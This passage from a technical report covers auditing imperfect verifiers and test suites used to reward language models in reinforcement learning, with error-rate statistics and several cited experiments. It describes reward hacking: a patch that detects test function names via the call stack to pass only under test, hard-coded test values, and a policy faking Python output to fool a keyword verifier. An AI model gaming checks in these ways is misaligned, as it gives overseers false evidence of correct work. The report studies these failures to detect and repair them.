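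### Recovering true accuracy from the mean reward

Once the tester knows both error rates, the mean reward reveals how often the policy is really right. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In this report's terms it is

$$\text{share correct} = \frac{\text{mean reward} - \text{FPR}}{J}$$

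For the 1,000 rollouts, this gives (0.39 − 0.05)/0.85 = 0.40, which is the true share.

The formula is useful for estimating the fraction of correct rollouts in other batches where the verifier has the same error rates. For example, if a later batch has a mean reward of 0.475, the estimate is (0.475 − 0.05)/0.85, or 50% correct. The batch that supplied the labels doesn't need the formula, because the weighted table already gives this fraction.

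The formula also shows that the mean reward overstates the share correct when that share is below FPR/(FPR + FNR) and understates it when the share is above. With the table's rates, the crossover is at one third. If the policy improves from 10% to 40% correct, the mean reward rises from 13.5% to 39%, so it goes from 3.5 points above the share correct to 1 point below it, even though the verifier hasn't changed.

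Dividing by J magnifies any mistake in the estimated rates. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the result, where θ is the share correct, R is the mean reward over n unlabelled rollouts, and the labels cover m₀ wrong and m₁ correct responses:

$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{R(1-R)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\frac{\text{FNR}(1-\text{FNR})}{m_1}\right]$$

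Suppose n is very large, 40% of responses are correct, and the tester wants to estimate that share to within 5 percentage points. With the table's verifier, about 134 labels are enough if they are split evenly between wrong and correct responses. Labelling a random sample and ignoring the verifier would take about 370. But if the FPR and FNR were both 35%, making J 0.3, the correction would need about 4,000 labels, and the tester would do better to ignore the verifier. The formula is not exact for labels sampled by verdict, so the bootstrap is safer for those.

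The corrected rate can be negative. If the mean reward is 4% and the estimated FPR is 5%, the formula gives about −1%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such results to zero when it uses the correction to estimate how often reviewers of scientific papers make similar comments. That is reasonable when sampling error could explain why the mean reward is below the estimated FPR. A larger gap suggests that the error rates don't apply to these rollouts, and setting the result to zero would hide this.

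Alternatively, the tester can avoid dividing by J by estimating the reward gap from the labels and subtracting it from the mean reward. In the example, the tester estimates from the labels that there are 31.2 wrong acceptances and 39.7 wrong rejections, a gap of −0.8 points, so the estimate is 39% + 0.8%, or 39.8%. Statisticians call this *prediction-powered inference*. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that it has a lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen formula in large samples, assuming that the labelled responses are a random subset of the full batch.

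The choice between the two methods matters if the labels are old. Suppose the tester audited the policy when it was 10% correct, found that the mean reward was 3.5 points too high, and later sees a mean reward of 39%. Subtracting the old gap gives 35.5%, while Rogan–Gladen gives the true 40%, provided FPR and FNR stayed the same. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen for this reason.

Fiedler's results show that relying on that proviso is risky. In a simulation where model B was 5 points more accurate than model A, and the judge's J was 0.3 for A and 0.6 for B, correcting both models with one set of error rates was worse than not correcting them. In the tests on MMLU-Pro, a shared correction produced a confident but wrong ranking of two models. Two checkpoints of the same policy may differ less than two models from different companies, but it is safest to label some rollouts from each checkpoint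 being compared.

### Rollouts from the same prompt

All the intervals so far treat each label as independent, but labels for rollouts of the same prompt are not. These rollouts answer the same question, often with the answer in the same form, so a checker that misreads one will probably misread others.

The correlation of 0.53 that Gupta and Joshi quote for this effect comes from Xin's follow-up study. Xin sampled eight responses from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to each of 24,998 mathematics problems and calculated the *intraclass correlation* of the verifier's errors. This correlation is 0 if errors on the same prompt are no more alike than errors on different prompts, and 1 if the verifier errs on either all eight responses or none for every prompt. The estimate was 0.530, with a 95% interval from 0.500 to 0.560.

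The formula used earlier for panels of judges applies here too. Its denominator is called the *design effect*. With k labels per prompt and a correlation of ρ, it is

$$1 + (k-1)\rho = 1 + 7 \times 0.53 \approx 4.7$$

Dividing the number of labels by the design effect gives the number of independent labels that would be equally informative. For 800 labels:

| Labels per prompt | Prompts | Design effect | Equivalent independent labels |
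|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 1.00 | 800 |
| 2 | 400 | 1.53 | 523 |
| 4 | 200 | 2.59 | 309 |
| 8 | 100 | 4.71 | 170 |

The simplest remedy is to label at most one or two rollouts per prompt, which requires no extra labelling if the batch covers enough prompts. If the 200 accepted rollouts in the example had been complete groups from 25 prompts, they would have been equivalent to only about 42 independent labels, and the interval for the false share would have widened from 5.0–12.6% to about 3–20%.

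The correlation doesn't show that the verifier's mistakes on a prompt cause one another. Suppose the verifier errs at random on 1% of responses to easy problems and 40% of responses to hard ones. Errors will cluster on the hard problems even though they are independent given the problem. Xin acknowledges that prompt difficulty may explain part of the correlation but does not try to separate out its effect. The cause doesn't matter for the width of an interval, since the tester still learns little about the other problems from eight labels on one hard problem.

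The value of 0.53 may not carry over to another audit. Xin calculated it from the verdicts of rule-based checkers rather than the human labels, so a trusted check might have given a different figure. It also varied with the form of the answer, from about zero for answers with units to 0.69 for square roots. For answers that were large numbers, the estimate rose from 0 to 0.66 as the sample grew from 29 groups to 243, and Xin recommends using at least 100 groups. A partial run with a larger model gave 0.66 overall.

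A tester who has already labelled several rollouts per prompt can account for the clustering by resampling whole prompts in the bootstrap. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* does this with scientific papers as the clusters. In each of 10,000 rounds, the researchers redrew 82 papers with all their pairs of comments, redrew the classifier's error rates, and applied the Rogan–Gladen formula. The resulting interval reflects both the clustering and the limited number of labels. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for evaluation statistics, cites evidence that standard errors can more than triple once the calculation accounts for repeated samples of the same item.

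### When the trusted check or the reference is wrong

Even a small error rate in the trusted check can distort an audit. Suppose it mislabels 2% of responses at random. On the 1,000 rollouts, it would label about 7 of the 360 correctly accepted responses as wrong, and about 11 of the 570 correctly rejected ones as correct. The estimated FPR would rise from 5% to 6.1% and the FNR from 10% to 12.5%. The relative distortion is larger for a better verifier. If the true FPR were 0.5%, the same labelling error rate would raise the estimate to 1.7%, and most of the apparent false positives would be labelling mistakes. It is therefore worth checking every apparent verifier error a second time, along with a random sample of the cases where the label and the verdict agree.

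Mistakes that the trusted check shares with the verifier instead lower the estimated error rate, because the audit counts no error when both are wrong about the same response. The most likely cause is an error in the answer key. A labeller who only compares answers with a wrong key will approve the verifier's rejection of a correct response. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which researchers collected a model's "wrong" answers to use as deliberately bad labels, then found that 16.4% of them were right, because the reference was incomplete or the comparison had failed. In a sample of problems about writing database queries, 62% had annotation errors.

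Labellers should record two judgements: whether the response matches the reference and whether it solves the problem. If the goal is to reward correct answers, only the second should be used to calculate the FPR and FNR. Comparing the two judgements shows whether to repair the verifier or the dataset. Solving every problem from scratch takes a lot of work, so a tester can start with prompts where most rollouts give the same answer but the verifier rejects it.

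For the remaining judgement calls, two people can label each response independently, and a third can settle disagreements using a written rule. Some cases will stay ambiguous, such as a rounded answer to a question that doesn't mention rounding. The tester can calculate the rates twice, counting these cases once as wrong and once as correct. If 5 of the 200 rejected responses were ambiguous, in addition to the 13 that were clearly correct, the FNR would be between 10.0% and 13.3%.

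High agreement between labellers is reassuring only if they worked separately. In Xin's follow-up study, both annotators labelled the same 200 responses and agreed on every one. Xin considers this agreement surprisingly high for a task with ambiguous cases and notes that the two might share assumptions. Xin recommends a blinded repeat, with rules for settling disagreements fixed in advance.

Many audits use language models as labellers, and people then have to check the labels. Xu and colleagues counted a rejected response as correct only if two models labelled it correct. They read 200 of those responses and found one mistake. This is good evidence that few of the 87,000 responses counted as correct were wrong (the Wilson interval reaches 2.8%), but it gives no information about correct responses that either model labelled incorrect. The 38.5% is therefore more likely to be too low than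 too high. Huang and colleagues compared their labelling model with people on 1,000 examples from across their datasets, which can reveal mistakes in both directions.

The responses for this human check should come from the same sampling scheme as the audit, with the same weights. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), a study of content moderation, explains that a labelling model's errors may concentrate in the kind of item the scheme oversamples. If so, the labeller's error rates estimated from a convenient set of easy examples would be wrong, as would any correction based on them.

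A trusted check that runs more tests can still be unreliable. Gupta and Joshi report that only about half of the programs that one extended test suite flagged as false positives were wrong.

### How many labels to collect

To estimate a share p to within h either way, a tester needs about 1.96² × p(1 − p)/h² independent labels. For the FPR and FNR, the weighting changes the answer. One extra percentage point of errors among the 390 accepted rollouts means 3.9 more false positives out of 600 wrong responses, which raises the FPR by about 0.6 points. One extra point among the 610 rejected rollouts means 6.1 more false negatives out of only 400 correct responses, which raises the FNR by about 1.4 points. For a policy and verifier like those in the table, the approximate requirements are:

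| Precision wanted | Accepted rollouts to label, for the FPR | Rejected rollouts to label, for the FNR |
|---|---|---|
| ± 3 points | 115 | 490 |
| ± 2 points | 260 | 1,110 |
| ± 1 point | 1,040 | 4,430 |

Halving the width of the confidence interval takes four times as many labels. These numbers assume one rollout per prompt, so a tester who labels several rollouts per prompt needs to multiply them by the design effect. The batch of 1,000 rollouts contains only 610 rejections, so the finer targets also need a larger batch.

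The proportions will differ for another policy, so it makes sense to label perhaps 50 rollouts from each group first, calculate rough error rates, and then decide how to divide the remaining labels. If the main worry is that the policy will learn to exploit the verifier, most of those labels should go to accepted rollouts. The tester should fix the total number of labels before seeing the full results, because stopping as soon as the estimated error rate looks good biases it downward.

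Gupta and Joshi recommend that studies publish both error rates, or J and its interval, measured on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. Even a large set of labels can miss a rare error. An error that occurs in one accepted rollout in a thousand has a 74% chance of not appearing among 300 labels, so a clean audit doesn't justify leaving a certified false positive unrepaired.

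## Auditing the test suites that reward code

For code, a larger test suite can do some of the labelling that would otherwise need people or a strong model. The tester compares the larger suite's verdicts with those of the suite that will set the reward.

### Why the same wrong program keeps passing

Unit tests that check only the behaviour the task describes accept every correct program, but they also accept incorrect programs whose faults they don't trigger. Tests of short, self-contained functions therefore err mostly by accepting incorrect programs.

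*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python functions. The task is to return the elements that two lists share, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT's program sorted the shared elements and then converted the result to a set, which doesn't preserve order in Python. In the benchmark's tests, the lists shared elements such as 2, 3 and 4, which happen to come out of a set in order, so the program passed. But when both lists are [6, 8, 1], it returns 8, 1, 6.

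Liu and colleagues built EvalPlus to find such faults. ChatGPT generates difficult inputs from the reference solution, a program makes many variations of them (for example, by adding 1 to a number or dropping an item from a list), and the reference solution supplies the expected outputs. EvalPlus raised the average number of tests per problem from 9.6 to 764. The measured success rates of 26 models fell, with the largest drop between 19.3% and 28.9% depending on how many attempts a model was allowed. Two open models that had scored no higher than ChatGPT on the original tests scored higher than it on the new ones. But a mistake in the reference solution can make the expected outputs wrong, and some of HumanEval's reference solutions did contain mistakes.

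An error like the one in the sorting example persists throughout training. A fixed suite gives the same program the same verdict at every step, so sampling more rollouts doesn't average out the error.

### Scoring each task before training

A tester can find the weak spots before spending anything on training:

1. Sample about 16 programs for each training task from the untrained policy.
2. Run every program on the deployed suite and on the larger one.
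3. Mark a program as *suspect* if it passes the deployed suite and fails the larger one.
4. Give each task a score, its *leakiness*:

$$\text{leakiness} = \frac{\text{suspect programs}}{\text{programs that pass the deployed suite}}$$

5. Read the suspect programs from the tasks with the most of them, and decide each time whether the program or the larger suite is wrong.

If 10 of a task's 16 programs pass the deployed suite and 4 of those 10 fail the larger suite, the task's leakiness is 0.4. Leakiness is the false share for a single task, with the larger suite used in place of the trusted check. A task has no leakiness score if none of its programs pass the deployed suite.

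A leakiness score of zero can be weak evidence that a task's tests have no leaks. If only four programs pass and none is suspect, the true leakiness could still be as high as 0.60. In the experiment described next, the programs written during training exposed leaks in 74 tasks that this audit had scored as clean.

### Training on the original tests and on the extra ones

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, by Chuyifei Zhang, tests whether the audit predicts anything and whether the leaks matter. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO for 400 steps on 250 tasks from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises for which EvalPlus supplies extra tests. The original tests set the reward in one arm, and the extra tests alone set it in the other. The arms were otherwise identical, and each ran with five random seeds. Zhang repeated the experiment with models from two other families,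 deepseek-coder-1.3b-instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

The main analysis was *preregistered*, meaning that its question and threshold were recorded before the results existed. It tested whether training on the weaker tests lowers accuracy by 1.5 points or more on 292 held-out tasks, 128 from MBPP and 164 from HumanEval. When both arms were scored with the extra tests, the arm trained on those tests finished 0.20 points ahead, with a one-sided 95% upper bound of 0.75, which rules out a loss of 1.5 points. That margin is fairly wide, though, because training raised accuracy by only 2.3 to 2.9 points on the MBPP tasks and 1.6 to 1.7 on HumanEval. The result still allows a loss of 0.75 points, about a third of the gain.

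Training reward was 8.37 points higher in the arm with the original tests. Suspect programs made up about 8.8% of that arm's rollouts, so nearly all of the extra reward seems to have come from them. Anyone choosing between the suites by training reward would have picked the weaker one.

The audit predicted well which tasks would have a larger share of suspect rollouts among those rewarded. Across 216 tasks, the Spearman rank correlation between a task's leakiness before training and that share was 0.80, where 1 means identical order. Adjusting for task difficulty barely changed the correlation.

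| Finding | Status | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out cost of the weaker tests | Preregistered | 0.20 points, upper bound 0.75 |
| Correlation of leakiness with suspect rewards | Preregistered | 0.80; 0.81 and 0.70 in the other families |
| Suspect share of rewarded rollouts, leaky against clean tasks | Preregistered | 45.9% against 2.1% |
| Extra training reward from the weaker tests | Exploratory | 8.37 points |
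| Share of suspect programs that are really wrong | Exploratory | 48%, interval 36.4% to 60.5% |
| Held-out cost on the 47 leaky MBPP tasks alone | Exploratory | 1.60 points, reversed in the second family |

The last row is weak evidence for the worrying possibility that an average over all held-out tasks hides damage on the leaky ones, because the deepseek models showed a difference of 1.39 points in the opposite direction.

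Training on the weak tests apparently preserved errors that the models already made and taught them few new ones, which would explain why the false reward didn't do more harm. In about 12% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program was suspect, so all the positive advantage went to suspect code. Yet the suspect share of rewarded rollouts rose only from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last. Chuyifei Zhang also sampled programs from the three untrained models on 11 tasks with persistent errors. On 9 of those tasks (7 or 10 under other ways of counting), the suspect programs gave the same characteristic wrong output at least as often as after training.

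A preregistered extension to 800 steps in the two smaller families also found no growth, although a rise of four points could easily have gone undetected in the Llama runs. All these models have 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and write short functions. These results do not rule out the collapse that other exploitable false positives have caused.

### A disagreement is not yet a false positive

The extra tests are sometimes wrong too. Chuyifei Zhang used written rules for each task to classify all 2,821 suspect rollouts that the original tests rewarded in the first family. Only 1,342 (about 48%) were wrong. The interval around this percentage is wide because suspect programs cluster by task. In the other two families, the shares were 45% and 63%, but the 63% comes from a less thorough audit.

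Many of the other suspects failed because of faults in the extra tests:

- One task asks for the longest run of capital letters. The reference program overwrites its maximum with the newest run, even a shorter one, so for "Aaa" the tests demand 0 where the answer is 1. Of the 102 extra tests, 48 expect answers that a correct program doesn't give.
- Another task takes a whole number, but three of its tests supply decimals such as 1000000.0, which crash otherwise correct programs.
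- A third asks whether an expression's brackets balance. One test uses an empty string, and the task never says whether that counts as balanced.

Some programs were merely too slow for the larger inputs.

The estimate fell from 69% to 60% to 48% over successive versions of the rules, as the audit found more faults in the tests. Each revision could only lower the estimate, so 48% may still be slightly too high.

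With each task weighted equally, 81% of the suspects were really wrong. The gap between 81% and 48% means that the faulty tests are concentrated in tasks with many suspects, which is why step 5 starts there. Repairing the 18 worst tasks would remove about half of all suspect rewards, but some of those repairs need to be made in the larger suite.

The 48% also changes how to read the training comparison. The second arm withheld reward from many wrong programs, but also from a similar number that were correct or at least defensible, so it replaced some false positives with false negatives. The held-out difference of 0.20 points is therefore the effect of switching to this particular suite. A suite that removed only the false positives might have done better.

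Model judges could help with the reading while the policy is weak. Without running any code, GPT-5.6 ranked correct programs above the small models' wrong ones about 96% of the time, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro about 89%. On programs that DeepSeek-V4-Pro had written itself, its rate was only 62%. These results are exploratory and the two sets of programs differ, but they suggest that judges will be less useful for auditing a stronger policy.

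### Attacking the tests of larger software tasks

Coding agents train on repairs to real software projects, which often lack an extended test suite like EvalPlus's. An auditor can instead have a language model try to write a wrong patch that passes the tests. Rajan (2026) did this for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, then ran each passing patch alongside the project's own fix.

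Of the 25 patches that passed, 7 turned out to be correct: 5 made the same changes as the reference fix and 2 behaved identically. Some of the rest were blatant. One patch looked through the call stack for the names of two test functions and changed its behaviour only inside them. Another hard-coded the database name that the test used. Others were partial fixes that a reviewer might plausibly accept. The share of tasks with a wrong patch that passes therefore depends on what counts as wrong:

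| What counts as a wrong patch | Tasks out of 49 |
|---|---|
| It behaves differently from the reference fix on some input | 11 (22.4%) |
| A reader also judged it a hack | 8 (16.3%) |
| It differs on an input that the task describes | 4 (8.2%) |

The rate depends at least as much on the attacker. Claude Sonnet 5.5 raised the first figure to 57.8% when given part of the reference fix, and to 32.0% without it. A policy in training doesn't have the fix, so 32.0% is more relevant. Rajan's first version reported 28.6%, and Gupta and Joshi still quote almost the same number. Running the patches against the reference removed three tasks that passed only with the correct fix.

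The 49 tasks come from only two of the benchmark's 12 projects. A broader study, *SWE-ABS* (2026), strengthened the tests for 251 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, and the agents' success rates fell by an average of 14.56 percentage points. On R2E-Gym, a collection of training tasks, Rajan flagged 4 of 16, but the passing patches for at least one of the four seem to match the reference fix. Rajan had not stored the patches, so those labels are based on the description included with each attack.

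Attacks measure what a suite would accept from someone trying to beat it. To estimate what suites reward in practice, Rajan examined 873 rewarded attempts from the training data of an open coding agent. In 19.4% of them, the patch and the reference fix gave different answers for a case the task describes. A model reviewed these differences and judged 6.9% of the attempts to be wrong fixes. The figure was 5.4% for a set of R2E-Gym attempts and 2.3% for a newer dataset from NVIDIA. No person checked the model's verdicts, and these false shares are probably too low because each patch was tested on only a few extra inputs.

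### Tests that ask for more than the task says

Repository tests can also reject correct programs, as OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified. The test writers had seen the fix and could rely on its details. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that ran the MBPP experiment, looked for this problem in SWE-Gym, another training collection. Two language models checked every assertion that a fix must satisfy. When either model flagged an assertion as too strict, coding agents wrote alternative fixes that followed the task but differed in the detail the assertion checked. The team counted a task as flawed if its tests rejected an alternative that the models considered reasonable.

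By this standard, the tests for 1,091 of 2,001 tasks (55%) reject at least one correct fix. One task asks for a deprecation warning without giving its wording, but the hidden test requires the project's exact sentence. All eight rollouts in one training group added a warning. The two that passed had reproduced the sentence, and four others failed only that test, so GRPO was rewarding the policy for guessing the wording.

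The tests also accepted many wrong patches. At least 26.1% of the 1,854 distinct patches that passed were wrong, and the models couldn't determine whether another 37.3% were correct. So the rule that tests err mostly by accepting wrong code fits short functions better than repository work. The leakiness score cannot detect wrong rejections, because it covers only programs that the deployed suite accepts.

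Many developers drop tasks that the policy never solves. This removes many flawed tasks, but not the ones that affect training, because a group in which every rollout fails has no effect on GRPO. In Zhang and colleagues' sample of the original tasks, 74% of the never-solved tasks were flawed, compared with 20% of those solved sometimes. The flawed tasks that were sometimes solved passed the filter and supplied 19.5% of the groups that changed the policy.

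### Adding tests without adding errors

The obvious way to repair a weak test suite is to add tests that the wrong patches fail. Language models write such tests poorly without supervision. In Rajan's study, 65 of the 105 model-written tests that gave a clear result failed on the reference fix. One checked that a function decodes HTML, although the function is documented to encode it. A model judge could not replace running the tests. In one run, it reported that 7 of 8 weak tasks were repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one.

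A new test should at least pass on the reference fix and fail on the wrong patch, with a crash counting as a failure. Rajan later obtained tests that met both conditions for 290 of 324 wrong fixes. Such a test can still be so specific to the reference that it rejects other correct solutions. For its final results, *SWE-ABS* corrected 53 tasks whose new tests were overfitted. To avoid this problem, Zhang and colleagues kept a test only if it also passed on every patch they had not labelled a false positive.

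Evidence is mixed on whether stronger tests train a better policy. Zhang and colleagues added tests to 143 of 512 tasks and trained a 9-billion-parameter model. The training reward on those 143 tasks fell by about 13 points, but held-out scores on two benchmarks changed by −0.1 and +1.1 points, well within the variation between seeds. The new tests caught only a quarter of the false positives in a sample of rewarded patches, so most of the false reward remained.

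Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic-SWE*, found a clear benefit from strengthening weak tests. They audited 17,861 tasks and judged that the tests for 5,351 of them would reward a plausible wrong patch. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 4,889 of these weak tasks, once with the original tests and once with stronger ones. With the stronger tests, the model solved 59.1% of held-out tasks after 200 steps, while the run with the original tests never exceeded 55.5% in 350 steps. Most comparisons in the paper use a single run per condition, so the size of the gain is uncertain. One likely reason for the different result is that every task in this comparison originally had weak tests.

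Both experiments scored held-out patches with the benchmarks' own tests, which also accept some wrong patches, so neither can show whether the policy trained on stronger tests writes fewer wrong patches.

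## What error rates predict about training

An audit measures the verifier's FPR and FNR on the current policy's outputs. How well these rates predict the rest of the run depends on whether the verifier's errors are random or systematic. If the errors are random, the two rates determine how much they weaken the learning signal. If the errors are systematic, the rates are less reliable predictors because the policy can learn to trigger or avoid the errors, which changes the rates.

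### Random errors weaken the signal

If the errors are random, the verifier accepts every correct response with probability 1 − FNR and every wrong one with probability FPR. The expected reward is therefore

$$\text{expected reward} = \text{FPR} + J \times c$$

where c is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. For the verifier in the first section's table, this is 0.05 + 0.85c. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which removes the FPR because every rollout receives it. On average, a correct response then earns 0.85 more than a wrong one, instead of 1 more.

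GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the reward, σ. Rad and colleagues show that the average advantage of correct responses exceeds that of wrong ones by J/σ. For large groups, this gives:

| Share of responses correct | Gap with a perfect verifier | Gap with the table's verifier | Signal that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.04 | 1.74 | 85% |
| 10% | 3.33 | 2.49 | 75% |
| 1% | 10.05 | 3.62 | 36% |

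The same error rates do more harm on hard prompts. If a verifier accepts 90% of correct responses and 5% of incorrect ones, and only 1% of responses are correct, about 85% of the accepted responses are wrong. The update still favors correct responses on average, because the verifier accepts them at a higher rate.

### Learning, drift and unlearning

Rad and colleagues turn this gap into an equation for the share of wrong responses to a prompt, p. In the simplest case, with one kind of correct response and one kind of wrong response, p changes over time at the rate

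$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where η is the learning rate. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J sets the direction. If J is above zero, wrong responses die out. If J is zero, the policy drifts without improving. If J is below zero, wrong responses take over. The last factor makes learning fastest on prompts of medium difficulty, and a policy that never answers a prompt correctly cannot start learning from it.

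They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems for 1,410 steps and randomly flipping the verdicts of the unit tests. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt. The results are averages over five runs:

| J | FPR | FNR | Solved after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
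| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% | −12.6 |

The direction of change matches the prediction in every row, but the speed does not always. At J = −0.1, the equation predicts a slow decline, initially about an eighth as fast as the improvement at J = 0.3 with no false positives, but the policy lost nearly all its ability. Rad and colleagues suggest that the failing policy wrote longer responses, which earned zero when they hit the length limit, and that this lowered J further.

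In the two rows with J = 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. The J/σ term explains this better than the formula the paper links it to, which describes the late stage of training and predicts better results for the verifier with no false negatives. For a policy that is right 12.8% of the time, J/σ is 1.56 if all the errors are false negatives and 0.68 if they are all false positives, because frequent false positives make the reward more variable.

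Rad and colleagues conclude that when J is above zero, noise slows learning but does not change where the policy ends up, which they call "rate, not fate". Their runs were too short to confirm this, since the noisy runs still trailed the clean ones when training stopped. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* found that the gap persisted when small Qwen2.5 models trained with many more rollouts per prompt. Adding rollouts is different from training for more steps, so this result doesn't directly refute the equation.

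The claim also holds only without the penalty that keeps the policy close to a reference model. With that penalty, the policy in Rad and colleagues' equation settles where the effects of the reward and the penalty balance. A lower J moves that point towards the reference model, so a noisy verifier lowers final accuracy however long the run lasts.

### An average can hide prompts that get worse

The equation applies to each prompt separately, while an audit usually reports one J for the whole dataset. Suppose J is 0.95 on 90% of prompts and −0.2 on the other 10%. The average is

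$$0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times (-0.2) = 0.835$$

which looks healthy, but the equation predicts that wrong answers will grow on the second group. If the policy starts at 40% correct on both groups, then reaches 100% on the first and 0% on the second, its overall accuracy rises from 40% to 90%. Neither the average J nor the accuracy curve would reveal the problem.

A wrong answer key can produce a J of −0.2. The verifier then rejects every correct response, so the FNR is 100%. If 20% of the wrong responses match the key, the FPR is 20%, and J is 1 − 0.2 − 1 = −0.2. As the policy learns to give the answer in the key, the FPR rises and J falls towards −1. A tester should therefore calculate J separately for each source of problems and each form of answer, where there are enough labels to do so.

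The equation probably exaggerates the damage to other prompts, because all prompts train the same network and what it learns from one can improve its answers to another. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that flipped the rewards for 40% of questions, making J equal to −1 on those questions. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without flips. But in the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were flipped, so the average J at which training fails differs between models.

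### The same J with different results

Even random errors can have different effects at the same J, depending on how they fall within a group. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP, where each problem has three tests and the reward is the share of tests passed. They flipped 10% of test results in four ways, which gives a J of 0.8 each time:

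| What each random flip changes | Final validation reward |
|---|---|
| Nothing (clean training) | 0.884 |
| All results for a whole group of rollouts | 0.883 |
| One test for a whole group | 0.881 |
| All tests for one rollout | 0.863 |
| One test for one rollout | 0.852 |

Flipping the verdict on every rollout in a group reverses every advantage. If this happens with probability f, the average advantage is (1 − 2f) times the clean one, so the updates still point the right way on average for any f below one half. Flipping the verdict on a single rollout can create nonzero advantages where all should be zero. In a group of eight correct rollouts, falsely rejecting one gives it an advantage of −2.65, whereas rejecting all eight gives every rollout an advantage of zero.

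With whole-group flips, the average reward late in training stayed within 1 point of clean training up to a flip rate of 20% and within about 2 points at 30%, then dropped substantially at 40%. The title is stronger than this evidence supports. There were only 90 validation problems, and the 95% interval at a 20% flip rate runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Most of the runs with other kinds of flip used only one or two seeds.

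Plesner and colleagues also drew new flips each time a problem appeared, so no mistake persisted long enough for the policy to learn it. They state that the experiment does not model a verifier's persistent blind spots. Real errors cluster within groups, as Xin's correlation of 0.53 suggests, and many also recur every time the policy sees the prompt.

### When the policy changes the error rate

A deterministic verifier always gives the same response the same verdict, so its FPR depends on which wrong answers the policy writes. If s_k is the share of wrong responses that are of type k, and a_k is 1 if the verifier accepts that type and 0 if it doesn't, then

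$$\text{FPR} = \sum_k s_k\, a_k$$

Suppose the verifier accepts only one type of wrong answer. If that type grows from 2% to 60% of the policy's wrong answers, the FPR also grows from 2% to 60%, although the verifier has not changed. With a constant FNR of 10%, J falls from 0.88 to 0.30.

Training can cause this growth, because an accepted wrong answer gets the same advantage as an accepted correct one. Rad and colleagues show that when several kinds of correct response compete, the one that starts out most common eventually displaces the others. The same should happen with a kind of wrong answer that a deterministic verifier accepts, since it is rewarded as if it were correct. If 3% of a policy's initial responses to a hard prompt are correct and 5% are of an accepted wrong type, training should favor the wrong type.

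### Delay, plateau and collapse

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested systematic errors in a setting where they could always compute the right verdict. The policy had to solve sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The researchers started with an exact checker and added one error at a time, then trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B with a variant of GRPO for up to 500 steps. The table gives each model's accuracy on 500 new problems:

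| Error added to the verifier | Qwen | OLMo | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 20.6% | 16.2% | |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct responses | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong responses | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejects correct responses that contain `\[` | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
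| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

In a *delay*, accuracy lags behind clean training but eventually reaches a similar level. In a *plateau*, it rises and then stalls at a lower level. In a *collapse*, it falls. The term "delay" overstates the recovery of OLMo with random false negatives, which still trailed clean training by 13.5 points at the end.

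Systematic false negatives did little lasting harm because the policy could avoid them. In the most extreme test, the verifier rejected every response in English. The FNR started near 100%, so J was near zero, which seemed to predict no learning. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, OLMo learned to trigger errors in the language detector by repeating English words, and both then improved at arithmetic. The policy can avoid false negatives only if the verifier accepts some alternative, so it can learn nothing in a subject area where the verifier rejects every answer.

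When the verifier accepted answers within a margin of the right one, the FPR rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. Training plateaued because almost every rollout then earned the same reward, which left the policy little to learn from.

The collapse is harder to explain with J. The "python" verifier accepted every correct answer, so its J was 1 minus the FPR and could not be negative. Rad and colleagues' equation therefore predicts improvement or, at worst, no change. But the equation assumes that all wrong responses are equally likely to be accepted, and this verifier accepted one style of response every time. The policy learned to write imitation Python code followed by an invented output. In one example it gave −33.0534 for a sum that equals 79.637.

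The results held across three random seeds and in a repeat with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. The main limitation is that the researchers planted simple errors in a single arithmetic task, whereas a real verifier may have several interacting flaws.

### Which errors the policy learns to exploit

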